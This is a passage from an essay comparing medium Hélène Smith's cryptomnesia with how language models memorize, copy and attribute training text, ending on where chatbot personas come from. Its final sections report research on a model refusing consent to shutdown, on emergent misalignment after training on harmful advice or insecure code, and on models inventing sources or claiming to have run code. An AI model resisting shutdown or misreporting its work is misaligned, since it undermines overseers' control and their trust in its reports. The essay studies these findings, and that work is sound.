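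The leading explanation for these mistakes is the source-monitoring framework, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out in *Source Monitoring* (1993). Gingerich and Sullivan reviewed two decades of research in *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013) and found it the most plausible account. According to this theory, people infer a memory's source from whatever else they remember, because the memory isn't stored with a label giving its source. Remembered sights, sounds and surroundings suggest that something really happened, while traces of mental effort suggest that they thought of it themselves. People can check these clues slowly and carefully or go by a quick impression, which is more likely when they are busy with something else.

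Elliman summarises four experiments from 1997 in which Marsh, Landau and Hicks tested what affects unconscious copying. People copied more when they were trying to solve a problem than when their main task was to say where ideas had come from. Telling them to watch the sources of their new ideas reduced the copying, and making them hurry increased it. They were also more careful when alone with the experimenter than in a more anonymous setting. In *Contexts of Cryptomnesia*, Macrae, Bodenhausen and Calvini found that distraction and the similarity between sources also affected people's mistakes.

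A séance resembled the conditions that produced the most copying. The sitters wanted Hélène Smith to tell them more about Mars or India, and she was not trying to work out where each detail came from. But she was performing for people who knew her and wrote down what she said, which should have made her more careful if she reacted like the students. Nobody knows whether being watched has the same effect on someone in a trance.

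The theory does help explain why Hélène Smith trusted her visions. She heard the Martians speak and saw their letters in front of her, with no sense of producing any of it. People normally use these signs to tell real events from imagined ones. Elliman mentions a 2007 study by Preston and Wegner, who found that a sense of effort makes people feel more strongly that a thought is theirs. Changing the cues to effort while people solved problems could lead them to claim solutions that were not their own. A lack of felt effort could therefore have made Smith's visions seem to come from someone else, though it would not explain why she had them.

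### Improving someone else's idea

Outside the laboratory, people usually think about an idea, and may change it, before they repeat it. Stark, Perfect and Newstead therefore asked people to imagine some of the group's ideas and to improve others. A week later, people were much more likely to claim an idea as their own if they had improved it.

Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, wondered whether this happened because people had adapted the ideas to their own lives. Someone who improves the idea of using a brick as a doorstop may picture it at home, in a colour that suits the carpet. They asked groups of four for new uses for objects in one experiment and for ways to improve student life in another. Everyone then wrote down three improvements to some of the ideas for their own benefit, and three improvements to others for the benefit of someone over 65. After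 a week, they tried to recall only the ideas that they had originally suggested. The table shows how many of the other members' ideas each person wrongly claimed, on average, out of twelve in each row:

| What the person had done with the ideas | Uses for objects | Student life |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Imagined them | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Improved them for themselves | 1.37 | 1.59 |
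| Improved them for an older person | 1.35 | 1.59 |

It made no difference whom the improvements were for. Perfect and Stark think the work itself causes the false claims, because improving an idea feels much like having one, and people who later remember improving it think they came up with it. In earlier experiments, improving ideas twice led to as many as thirteen times the usual number of false claims.

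Marsh and Bower proposed a rival explanation, that people claim whatever they remember most strongly. Marsh and Landau found some support for this in 1995. They measured how quickly people recognised words, which indicates how active the words are in memory, and people responded faster to the partner's words that they later copied. But memory strength cannot explain why improving an idea increases false claims, because imagining an idea helps people remember their own ideas just as well and hardly increases false claims. Elliman also had people read ideas aloud, expecting them to later confuse ideas heard in their own voice with ideas they had thought of, but only improving ideas increased the copying.

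Coincidence can't explain the effect either. Someone guessing popular ideas would produce improved and unimproved ones about equally often. The improvement experiments are therefore better evidence of mistaken memory than the original rates of copying.

According to a summary in *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature*, Stark and Perfect repeated the experiment in 2007 but replaced the recall task with questions about where each idea had come from. People still mistook other people's ideas for their own after improving them. Elliman gives the rates as 8.8% for improved ideas and about 3% for ideas people had imagined or simply heard again.

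Hélène Smith improved other people's suggestions for years. When Lemaître wanted to know what was happening on other planets, she described Mars to him, complete with carriages, a language and an alphabet. The experiments suggest that this work would have made it harder for her to remember how much of it other people had suggested. Unlike the students in the experiments, who claimed other people's ideas as their own, she credited Martians and spirits.

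### Giving ideas away

Brown and Murphy could not have detected that second mistake, because they never asked their students to recall what the others had said. In one experiment by Hollins and colleagues, pairs of people named examples of categories such as furniture and sports, then came back after a day and again after a week. Each time, they wrote the answers they remembered in two columns, one for their own and one for their partner's. After a day, they put 9% of the partner's answers in their own column and 6% of their own answers in the partner's. After a week, the figures were 22% and 17%.

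The difference between the two kinds of mistake was too small to be reliable. When Hollins and colleagues asked people to recall only their own answers or only their partner's, the lists of the partner's answers contained about twice the proportion of wrong ones. One reason is that people remember their own answers better, so these come to mind more readily whichever list they are writing. People confuse their own answers with their partner's in both directions, so the greed for credit that the word "plagiarism" suggests does not fully explain their mistakes.

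Hollins and colleagues also describe what psychologists call the "it-had-to-be-you" effect. When people think they recognise something that is new, they usually attribute it to someone else. They seem to reason that they would remember thinking of it themselves.

Crediting one's own idea to a partner is closer to Hélène Smith's mistake than the unconscious copying for which these experiments are named. Nearly all the experiments concern people who mistake an old memory for a new idea of their own, whereas she mistook her memories for messages from outside. She probably invented most of the Martian language herself, but she credited all of it to others. However, the students who made this mistake credited their ideas to a real partner who had been in the room, so their confusion doesn't explain how someone comes to believe in a partner who does not exist.

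### Animals for another planet

In the early 1990s, Thomas Ward studied how people invent things by asking students to draw animals that might live on another planet. Most drew symmetrical creatures with sense organs and limbs, even when he told them to use their wildest imaginations and not to worry about whether the animal was believable. Students who said they had started from a particular animal on Earth drew the least original creatures.

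Less imaginative people may just be more likely to start from a real animal, so that last finding does not show that thinking of one limits the imagination. Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993), in *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, therefore supplied the examples. They gave some students 90 seconds to look at three imaginary creatures, all with four legs, a tail and antennae, and showed no examples to another group. Both groups then had twenty minutes to draw as many new creatures as they could. Students in each group drew about three on average. Tails appeared on 37% of the creatures by students who had seen the examples and on 15% of the others, and antennae on 17% and 5%. The difference in four-legged creatures was too small to draw a conclusion from. A parallel task with toys gave similar results.

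In a second experiment, some students waited 23 minutes between seeing the examples and drawing the creatures. They still used more of the examples' features than students who had seen no examples (26% against 10%, averaged over the three features).

The students might have assumed that the experimenters wanted something like the examples. The third experiment therefore added a group whom the experimenters told to make their creatures as different from the examples as possible, and another whom they told to make them similar:

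| Group | Antennae | Tail | Four legs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 20% | 16% | 13% | 16% |
| Examples only | 21% | 34% | 20% | 25% |
| Examples, told to be different | 23% | 53% | 22% | 33% |
| Examples, told to be similar | 31% | 62% | 39% | 44% |

The examples still influenced students who tried to be different. Their average was even higher than that of students with no special instructions, though the difference could be due to chance. Asking students for similar creatures did raise the average, so those with no special instructions had probably not been copying on purpose.

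The differences in the table are less dramatic than they look, because tails account for about three-quarters of the difference between the students who tried to be different and those who had seen no examples, and antennae for very little of it. The instruction was also vague, since it did not tell students to avoid tails. Smith and colleagues describe an earlier study by Jansson and Smith that used more specific instructions. Engineering students and professional designers copied features of a sample design even when the researchers explicitly told them not to. They also copied omissions, so if the sample measuring cup for blind people had no device to prevent overflowing, their own cups tended to have none either.

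None of this is strictly cryptomnesia, because the students had seen the creatures less than half an hour earlier and could hardly have forgotten them. At most, they failed to notice how much the examples were influencing them.

### Mars as an ordinary invention

Hélène Smith's Mars seems typical when compared with these drawings. Her Martians had eyes, hands and robes, ate dinner off plates and fed their babies through tubes. Even the dwarfs had heads, noses and fingernails, though in unusual sizes. University students invent in much the same way, although Flournoy thought a childish part of Smith's mind had produced Mars.

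Flournoy's complaints of October 1898 resemble the experimenters' instruction to be different, but were more detailed. Hélène Smith responded to some of them by introducing the dwarfs and their language, but she still replaced French words one at a time, much as the students who tried to be different kept drawing tails. French may have shaped the Martian word order in the same way. This is an analogy, however, since the experimenters asked for animals, toys and cups rather than grammars.

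A study by Marsh, Bink and Hicks helps explain the oriental scenery. People who were shown example creatures whose shared features all related to hostility then drew creatures with hostile features that were in none of the examples. Unscrambling sentences with a mildly hostile theme had a similar effect. A general impression can therefore shape an invention without supplying any of its details. If Hélène Smith had a vague idea of the East from pictures and stories, she could have invented Astané's costume and the pagoda-like houses from it, and Flournoy could have searched every library in Geneva without finding a source for them.

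More recent researchers have refined Ward's account. George and Wiley (2020), in *Need Something Different?*, write that people tend by default to rely too heavily on familiar or easily remembered information when thinking of new uses for common objects. Shen and Gil (2023), in *How to Build a Hybrid*, point out that hybrid creatures don't come from any single familiar thing, which is a problem for the view that people invent by modifying one. They argue that people nevertheless build hybrids according to five abstract patterns, involving such things as parts, symmetry and spatial orientation. Astané's pet, with its cabbage-like head, is a modest example of a hybrid.

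### Years, stories and trances

The longest delay in these experiments was a week. If Flournoy was right that Hélène Smith came across De Marlès's lines when she was young, she retained them in memory for perhaps fifteen or twenty years. Hollins and colleagues found that people remembered fewer answers after a week than after a day but made more mistakes about whose they were, so knowledge of the source can fade faster than the answers. Because the answers fade too, it would be rash to extend this trend to twenty years. Better evidence for such long delays comes from the woman who had read *Countess Maud* as a child.

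The students had also forgotten much less than Hélène Smith supposedly had. They knew they had sat in a group and listened to other people's ideas, and only lost track of which idea was whose. If she had come across De Marlès's lines and her denial was honest, she must have forgotten the whole occasion while remembering a name, a place and a date.

The material they copied was also short, usually a word or a single idea. Nobody asked them to continue a story for several years or to keep hundreds of invented words consistent. They were also awake. Distraction is the closest of these conditions to a trance, but a student's state while doing two tasks at once is not much like that of a woman who believes she is climbing a funeral pyre.

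A longer experiment could address several of these gaps. Researchers could give a class of schoolchildren a page about an imaginary Indian prince, with a made-up fortress and date, and give another class the same page with different names. Ten years later, they could ask both classes for a story set in India, with half of each class under hypnosis, and then ask them where they got the names. Because the facts would be false and unique to each page, a match could hardly be a coincidence or come from another book. The researchers would also learn how often such details return after ten years, which neither Flournoy nor his critics knew when they argued about De Marlès.

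## Copying from training data by language models

Researchers can run something like that classroom experiment on language models. A few developers publish all their training text, so anyone with enough computing power can check whether a passage was in it, count how often it appeared and see whether the model repeats it. Flournoy never had this kind of evidence for Hélène Smith and De Marlès.

### How a model memorizes a passage

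A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. During training, it estimates the probability of each possible next token at every point in a document. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers used to compute these estimates, to raise the probability of the token that came next. Most documents have only a small lasting effect on the parameters, because many other documents change the same numbers in different directions.

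A fairly small increase in the probability of each word can make a language model usually reproduce a sentence that it would otherwise almost never reproduce. For example, a model given the first four words of the invented sentence "The lighthouse keeper taught his seven geese to bow whenever the mail boat arrived" needs ten more to complete it exactly. If it gives the right word a probability of 50% each time, it will get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts. If the probability is 95%, it will get them all right about 60% of the time.

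Language models are most likely to memorize text that is repeated in their training data. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how memorization starts at a different point for each text as a model trains repeatedly on the same data, then increases to a maximum. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) tested a multilingual model by giving it the first half of 965 documents from the end of its training data. On average, the model's continuations differed clearly from the originals, but it partly reproduced a long Estonian medical text. The training data contained that text three times in Estonian and twice alongside translations, and also included versions in other languages.

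Exact copying is rare when a text is not repeated much in the training data. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) reports a similar test on Portuguese web pages, in which more than 99% of the continuations matched the original for six words or fewer. The test is strict because a single changed word ends the count, even if the model then returns to the original.

Larger models also memorize more. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) found that a smaller model memorized up to 50% less than a larger one trained on the same data.

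An unusual opening can help a model reproduce the rest of a passage, because many sentences contain "the lighthouse keeper" but hardly any contain "taught his seven geese". But distinctive wording matters most as evidence of copying. A model can often produce a common phrase without having memorized any particular document, but if it produces the seven geese and the mail boat, it has almost certainly copied them.

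### Exact copies, near copies and borrowed ideas

Lee, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Plagiarize?*, looked for three kinds of copying. The invented sentence can illustrate all of them:

| Kind of copying | What a model might write |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | He taught his seven geese to bow whenever the mail boat arrived. |
| Near copy | The man at the lighthouse had trained seven geese to bow each time the post boat came in. |
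| Borrowed idea | All winter a signalman drilled his hens until they curtsied to every passing train. |

A computer can find the exact copy by searching for the same run of words. To find the near copy, it has to recognise synonyms and changes in word order. The version with the signalman and his hens shares almost no words with the original, and someone who had never heard of the geese could have thought of it. Deciding whether a writer borrowed an idea therefore takes some judgement, even when the source is available.

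Lee and colleagues studied GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, because a replica of its training text was available. For each passage the model wrote, their program retrieved the ten most similar training documents and compared them with the passage piece by piece. They found all three kinds of copying, and larger versions of GPT-2 copied more than smaller ones. They counted an idea as borrowed only if the passage condensed or expanded the content of another text, so they would have missed a case like the hens. In a trial on examples with known answers, the program found 87% of the exact copies, 79% of the near copies and only 30% of the borrowed ideas, so their counts are minimums, especially for ideas.

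Even a perfect search cannot show that a match came from memory. Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of research on memorization, point out that a model may infer a fact that no document states. For example, if one page says a woman is a student of a certain professor and another says where he teaches, the model can work out which university she attends. They recommend, where possible, comparing the model with one that was not trained on the document.

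The study of code models compared its main model with a reference model that had less exposure to certain pieces of code. Both reproduced many of the pieces almost exactly, either because the code was standard and easy to predict or because the reference model had been trained on near-identical code from elsewhere. Only 0.3–1.0% of the pieces were reproduced almost exactly by the main model but not by the reference model. The raw count of near-exact matches therefore overstated the copying, as the raw count did in Brown and Murphy's experiment.

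### Searching the training text

OLMo is a family of models whose training text is public. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an OLMo model's answer with all of that text, roughly 3.2 billion documents, in about four and a half seconds.

The tool is fast because its makers indexed the training text in advance. The index lists every position in the text in alphabetical order of the words that follow it, so finding a phrase is like finding a word in a dictionary. For each word of the answer, the tool finds the longest run of words starting there that also appears in the training text. It then keeps the runs that are long or contain rare words, about 23 for an answer of average length, and shows up to ten documents for each.

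In one example, an OLMo model wrote a Tolkien-style story that included the words "I'm going on an adventure". The tool found the same words in hobbit fan fiction in the training data. The phrase is so ordinary that the model could have produced it without that document, and the tool's developers warn that a match does not show that the document caused the output.

Small changes can also hide a source from this kind of search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. The tool did well on very short pieces, but on pieces of more than 15 tokens it was much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source first. Each new name interrupted the match and left fragments that many other documents shared. The tool would fail completely on Smith's Martian, which replaced French word for word.

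### How much models copy in ordinary use

Most people do not try to make a model recite its training data, so in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta ordinary tasks such as writing a letter, a satire or a tutorial. Because these companies had not disclosed their training data, the researchers compared the answers with ten terabytes of web text from before April 2022. They counted every part of an answer that belonged to an exact match of at least 50 characters, or roughly eight or nine words, and adjusted for phrases already in the prompt.

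On average, 7–15% of a model's text matched the web in this way, and the rates were similar in two collections of real conversations. Explanatory writing contained at least three times as much matching text as creative writing, and the share was over 27% in encyclopedia articles. Long copies were rare. About 2.5% of the answers contained a match of 100 characters, and about one in 10,000 contained a match of 1,000. In one of the longest, Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes.

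The researchers also collected stories, film reviews and explanations that people had posted online after the models' training ended. In all three categories, the typical human text contained no matching text, while the typical text from some models contained as much as 7.5%. Human film reviews averaged over 7% because a few people had copied whole reviews. Of the 135 reviews that were at least 80% matching text, 101 repeated older reviews from the same website and 21 repeated reviews from other sites.

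This comparison does not show that memory explains the whole difference. Some of the matches were distinctive, but others were phrases like "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Chatbots tend to write in a more conventional style than people on internet forums, so they would probably match more web text even if they had memorized no particular page. A comparison of news articles is more convincing. The models wrote in much the same style about events from before and after their training ended, and the articles about earlier events contained almost twice as much matching text.

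Instructing models not to copy reduced the average share of matching text, from about 16% to about 6% for Meta's Llama models. But models given this instruction still occasionally reproduced 600 or 700 characters in a row. A request for originality may simply make unusual wording more likely, so the reduction doesn't mean that the models recognised copied passages and avoided them.

In 2026 Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, replaced the sample of web text with the models' own training data. They tested three base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as chat assistants. They looked for outputs with at least 50 tokens in a row from the training text, or about 150–200 characters:

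| What the model received | Outputs with a long exact match |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence resembling its training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The opening of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% |

Repetition in the training data partly explains the last row. A model with no prompt has no subject to write about and tends to fall back on text that was common in its training. Most of the long matches were licences, computer code, website templates and formulaic newspaper notices. The lowest figure came from a model that wrote mostly in Danish, while the researchers were searching an English collection. But two of the models also copied text that occurred only once in their training data, slightly more often without a prompt than when they were given the opening of a document.

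When a model was given the opening of a document, any text it copied usually came from elsewhere in the training data. About one in ten of these outputs contained a long match with the training data, but only 1.0–2.2% continued the document as the original did. The tests on Estonian and Portuguese documents checked only for the expected continuation, so they would have missed most copying of this kind.

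These percentages measure matching text, not the rate at which models copy. Aerni and colleagues measured how much of the text matched, counting matches short enough to include stock phrases, while Barmina and colleagues counted outputs with a much longer match. They also warn against applying their results to chat assistants, whose later training could make copying more or less common. Neither study measured close paraphrases or borrowed ideas.

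### Research proposals in other words

Borrowed ideas matter most in science, where a researcher may publish a model's proposal as new. An earlier study found that experts rated a model's proposals as more novel than people's. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked whether experts who were looking for plagiarism would still be impressed. They told 13 experts to assume that 50 documents written by models contained plagiarism and to search for the sources. They then wrote to the suspected sources' authors for confirmation.

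The original papers' authors confirmed that 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%, had taken all or much of their method from those papers without credit. The figure was 36% counting the cases in which the authors could not be reached. One proposal, which the earlier study had showcased, matched a published paper step by step but used the term "resonance graph" for what the paper called a weighted adjacency matrix.

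Experts who expect plagiarism may find too much of it, and in four cases the researchers whose work had supposedly been copied lowered the experts' score by at least two points out of five. The experts also had no human proposals to examine with the same suspicion, so the study cannot show that models borrow more than people do. The borrowed ideas may have come from papers given to the model rather than from its training data, because the program that wrote most of the proposals began by searching for relevant papers and giving them to the model.

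*Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026) argues that systems that develop a research plan in several steps plagiarize less. Six experts rated the novelty of plans in some fields at an average of four out of five. But nobody searched for sources the plans might have copied, and the showpiece proposal had also seemed novel until someone searched for its sources.

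Automatic checks for borrowed ideas have improved. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, had a model disguise each of 95 published papers as a new proposal in four ways, ranging from a simple change of voice to a complete restructuring. Their program divides each proposal into separate claims, compares each claim with those in earlier papers and passes the results to a model for a verdict. It rejected 367 of the 380 disguised papers and named the right source for all but one of them. However, it chose from at most twenty papers that always included the source, a much easier task than that of a reviewer who has to search the whole scientific literature.

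### Does the model know where its words came from?

A model can produce the sentence about the geese without anything in it connecting those words to a particular document. The training program uses each document to adjust the model's parameters but does not record which document caused which adjustment. A person who forgets a source usually knew it once, and Kampman's subject seemed to recover hers under hypnosis, but a model may never have stored the source.

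Models can name some sources because training documents often mention who said or wrote something. A model that has learned a famous line from a film may also have learned the film's title from the same page. But their attributions are unreliable. Aerni and colleagues found that models credited some quotations correctly, credited others to the wrong person and gave no source for the rest.

Gupta and Pruthi tested whether models could detect plagiarism from memory. They had GPT-4o rewrite 480 published papers as disguised proposals, then asked two models to identify the copying under different conditions:

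| What the model could use | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Its memory alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |
| A search for similar papers | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The original paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |

Both models could usually recognise the copying when given the source, so their main difficulty was finding the source. GPT-4o probably did better from memory because it had written the disguised versions itself. Every proposal in the test was a copy, so the test did not measure how often the models would have mistaken an original proposal for a copy.

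Models without a search tool have also invented many of the references they gave. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, mention earlier studies in which 86% and 91% of the references were fictitious. In other studies, between a quarter and nearly half of the real references did not support the statements they were cited for. Huang and colleagues tried to solve the problem by adding labels during training. The simplest method, which put each document's title at the end of its text, worked for exact quotations but poorly for facts stated in other words.

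They therefore also trained the model on questions and answers in both directions. Some questions named *Island Customs* and asked what the keeper taught his geese, while others gave the fact and asked for the title. This made citations more accurate by up to 30 percentage points compared with adding titles alone. The earlier *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) had likewise succeeded only when it varied the form of the training material.

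These experiments show that a model can learn to name sources if somebody supplies the labels, but not that ordinary models have hidden labels. Even a correct citation may not reveal where the model learned something. For long answers, Huang and colleagues checked whether the cited document supported the statement, but a model could cite a suitable document after learning the fact from a different one.

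### Words that the model did not choose

Other experiments test whether a model can tell its own words from words that someone else inserted into its response. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, showed Claude models a sentence and asked what word came to mind. He then forced the answer to be a random word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models usually replied that it was an accident.

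Lindsey could change this reply by adding a pattern of internal activity that he had identified as corresponding to the word "bread". When he added it while the model was processing the original sentence, before the forced answer, Claude Opus 4.1 was more likely to reply that it had meant to say "bread", and it made up a reason. Adding the pattern for an unrelated word did not have the same effect, nor did adding the "bread" pattern after the answer. The model's reply therefore seems to depend partly on whether a word fits its earlier activity, which suggests that it has some access to what it was about to say. But it also made up reasons, so a model's account of where an idea came from may be unreliable.

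Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a less obvious form of self-recognition. Chat models predicted the next word with more confidence when continuing their own text than when continuing another model's answer to the same question. The effect grew with model size and was essentially absent in base models. When told that someone else might have written the opening of its answer, one large model could often detect when this had happened. But the researchers could make it attribute an opening it had written freely to someone else by replacing its internal record of the question with that of a different question.

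None of these experiments used memorized text. Asvin G. and Lindsey point out that models also predict memorized passages with confidence. They ask, but do not answer, how a model distinguishes such passages from its own writing. A copied passage may well be harder to detect than a forced word, because it comes from the model's own predictions, fits its earlier activity and causes no surprise. If a model uses these signs to recognise its own words, it should mistake the copy for its own. People make the opposite mistake when an idea comes without effort and they infer that it is not theirs. A direct test would be to have a model recite a passage from its training data and then ask whether it composed the words.

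### "Automated plagiarism" and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, the mathematician Elchanan Mossel (2026) says he thinks that copying without attribution is built into language models. He calls it "automated plagiarism" because it happens whether or not the user intends it. He argues that models are known to reproduce text from their training data, and he expects them to reproduce proofs and ideas too, usually in other words. Models generally cannot trace their output to its sources, and users cannot trace it either, because companies keep the training data secret. A careful model will report only that it searched and found nothing similar, and the user will then make the false claim of originality.

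This is a plausible account of how honest people could publish copied work, but it is weak on how often that happens. The evidence for exact copying does not measure how often models repeat ideas, and Mossel offers an expectation rather than a measurement. Gupta and Pruthi's 24% provides some support, but it comes from a small study of models that have since been replaced.

Mossel also argues that nobody can test whether a model has reasoned or copied unless its developer releases the training data, the program and the model, and the researchers release their full conversation with it. These releases would help, but dates can also provide a test. Liu, Zhao and colleagues had a model write 3,000 research proposals and compared them with papers that appeared after its training ended. In 407 of the proposals, they found at least one idea that was in the later papers but not in the earlier ones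 they checked. The model could not have copied the later papers, but it could have taken an idea from an earlier paper they did not check, and some of the ideas may have been obvious next steps.

A reply to Mossel is that copying in some outputs does not limit what a model can produce in others. The best example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof on 20 November 2026, which he found with the company's model, Claude. The proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

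A computer check can show that a proof is correct but not that it is new. But mathematicians had been looking for this proof for 167 years, so the training data could not have contained it unless somebody had solved the problem without anyone noticing. The proof may well use published methods and results, as human proofs do, and Claude might fail to say where some of them came from. That would be poor attribution, but it would not make the proof a copy. Mossel's demand for the full conversation still matters for deciding how much credit Alpöge deserves. Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

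The proof shows that "automated plagiarism" does not describe everything that models do. Any particular research proposal or tutorial could still be copied, so each one needs a search for its source.

### Song lyrics in court

Courts have had to decide whether training models on protected works is lawful, and whether a model that has memorized such a work contains a copy of it. Mossel lists two American rulings on training from June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the court held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, an exception to American copyright, but that keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic reportedly settled for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the court ruled for Meta but stressed that its decision did not make training on protected text lawful in general.

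In November 2025 two European courts reached different conclusions about whether models contain copies of their training data. The High Court in London held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image generator was not itself an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures used to train it. On 11 November the Munich Regional Court found that OpenAI's models did contain copies of the lyrics of nine German songs, including "Atemlos". GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers, had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics largely unchanged in response to simple requests.

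OpenAI argued that its models stored no particular texts, only what they had learned from the training data as a whole, and that users were responsible for what they asked the models to write. The court concluded that the models had memorized the lyrics, which it considered too long and complex for the matches to be a coincidence. It held that a text spread across a model's parameters could still be a copy if simple requests could reproduce it. German law allows copying for automated text analysis, but the court held that this exception did not cover memorized lyrics. It also held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the lyrics in the chatbot's answers.

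The court inferred the source from the match, as Flournoy had done with De Marlès, but it had much better evidence of exposure because the lyrics were in the training data. It dismissed a separate claim that the chatbot had violated the songwriters' personal rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. The judgment was not final when the court issued it. OpenAI said it disagreed and was considering its next steps, which could include an appeal to the higher regional court in Munich.

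## Where a language model's characters come from

A search for matching words can find a copied passage, but not the source of a cheerful manner or an objection to being switched off. People who discuss where such traits come from often confuse three claims: that the parts of a persona come from the training data, that their combination is new, and that later training adds traits found in no text. All three can be true of the same character. Similarly, Hélène Smith's descriptions of Mars included trains and pagodas from Earth, combined in a way found in no known book, and dwarfs appeared in them after Flournoy complained.

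Each claim needs different evidence. The best way to show that a trait comes from the training data is to train two models that differ only in that data and see whether the trait changes. To show that a combination is new, researchers have to search for it and not find it, and the result is only as reliable as the search. To show that later training added a trait, they have to compare the model before and after and find the step that made the difference. Even then, the trait may already have been somewhere in the training data.

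Developers turn a base model into a chatbot through post-training. They train it further on conversations, partly by rewarding the answers they prefer, so that it reliably replies as one persona, usually called the Assistant.

### Performers and patchworks

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and colleagues, 2023) compares a chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre. Many characters would fit the opening of a conversation, and each new line rules some of them out. Because the program picks its words partly by chance, the same opening can lead to different characters. The comparison lets people talk about a chatbot's beliefs and wishes as they would talk about Hamlet's, without assuming the program itself has any.

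Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic propose a related theory in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). In their theory, a base model learns to simulate the people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training data, and post-training selects and refines one persona, the Assistant. The theory predicts that training a model on an answer will make the Assistant more like a character who would give that answer. This would explain emergent misalignment, in which a model trained only to write insecure computer code also starts to express a desire to harm people. The effect disappears if the users in the training examples ask for insecure code, presumably because an obliging character would also write it.

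*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) is more critical of the same process, suggesting that if post-training builds the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, the result may be a patchwork with values nobody intended.

Some of the best evidence for borrowed parts comes from details that make no sense for a computer program. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model that ran a vending-machine business and told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. These details resemble the copied mistakes that gave away some mediums' sources. No developer would have deliberately given the Assistant a blazer, so the model very probably drew on text about people, though nobody can say which.

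There is also evidence from inside the models. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that patterns of internal activity corresponding to character traits appear early in the training of a base model. Adding one of these patterns to the finished chatbot still changed its behaviour, which suggests that post-training had mostly rearranged existing traits. But Marks and colleagues warn that patterns learned from ordinary text may be easier to interpret than patterns learned later. If so, researchers would overestimate how many of a chatbot's traits come from the base model.

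### Hal and the villains

The first well-known attempt to trace a persona's trait to particular documents concerned a refusal to be shut down. Researchers told a 52-billion-parameter model that their experiment was over and asked whether it consented to being shut down. It replied that it enjoyed living and learning and did not consent. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, then estimated which training documents had most increased the probability of this reply. Influence functions estimate how the probability of an answer would change if one document had counted slightly more in training, without retraining the model.

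One of the most influential passages came from Arthur C. Clarke's sequel to *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The computer Hal says that he enjoys working with human beings, while a crew member keeps a hand near the cutoff switch and wonders whether Hal is lonely. Another influential document, according to *Story Imprinting* (2026), was about a person struggling to survive in the desert. Both texts and the model's reply have a character who wants to go on living, although the reply did not copy the passage about Hal and the desert story has no computer in it.

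Grosse and colleagues knew the model had read these documents. But their method gives only an estimate, and a high ranking does not prove that the model would have agreed to be shut down if it had never read about Hal.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) first made four publicly available models misbehave by training them on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They then asked the models open-ended questions on other subjects. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were malicious or otherwise misaligned, compared with less than 1% after training on good advice.

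They then used a program that breaks down a model's internal activity into many thousands of features, and looked for features that the harmful advice had strengthened. One of these was normally active when users tried to make a chatbot "evil" or "uncensored". When the researchers strengthened that feature in a well-behaved model, 62% of its answers became misaligned. Only about a fifth of the features they selected had a similar effect, but features chosen at random almost never did.

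To find out where such features came from, they ranked a million web pages by how strongly each page activated them. The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains on fan sites, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic blog posts on many subjects. These pages are plausible sources, but the researchers could not confirm that the models had been trained on them, because the developers of the four models had not published their training data and the pages came from another collection. Flournoy was in the same position with De Marlès.

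Unlike Flournoy, they could test the suspected source by training their subjects on it. They tidied up the pages and paired them with suitable questions, but training the models on these did not reproduce the behaviour. At most 4.6% of the answers were misaligned, and in that case about a third were incoherent. The researchers then had another model write new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. After training on these, up to 10.4% of one model's answers were misaligned and few were incoherent, compared with 4.0% misaligned when the questions and answers were based on random web pages.

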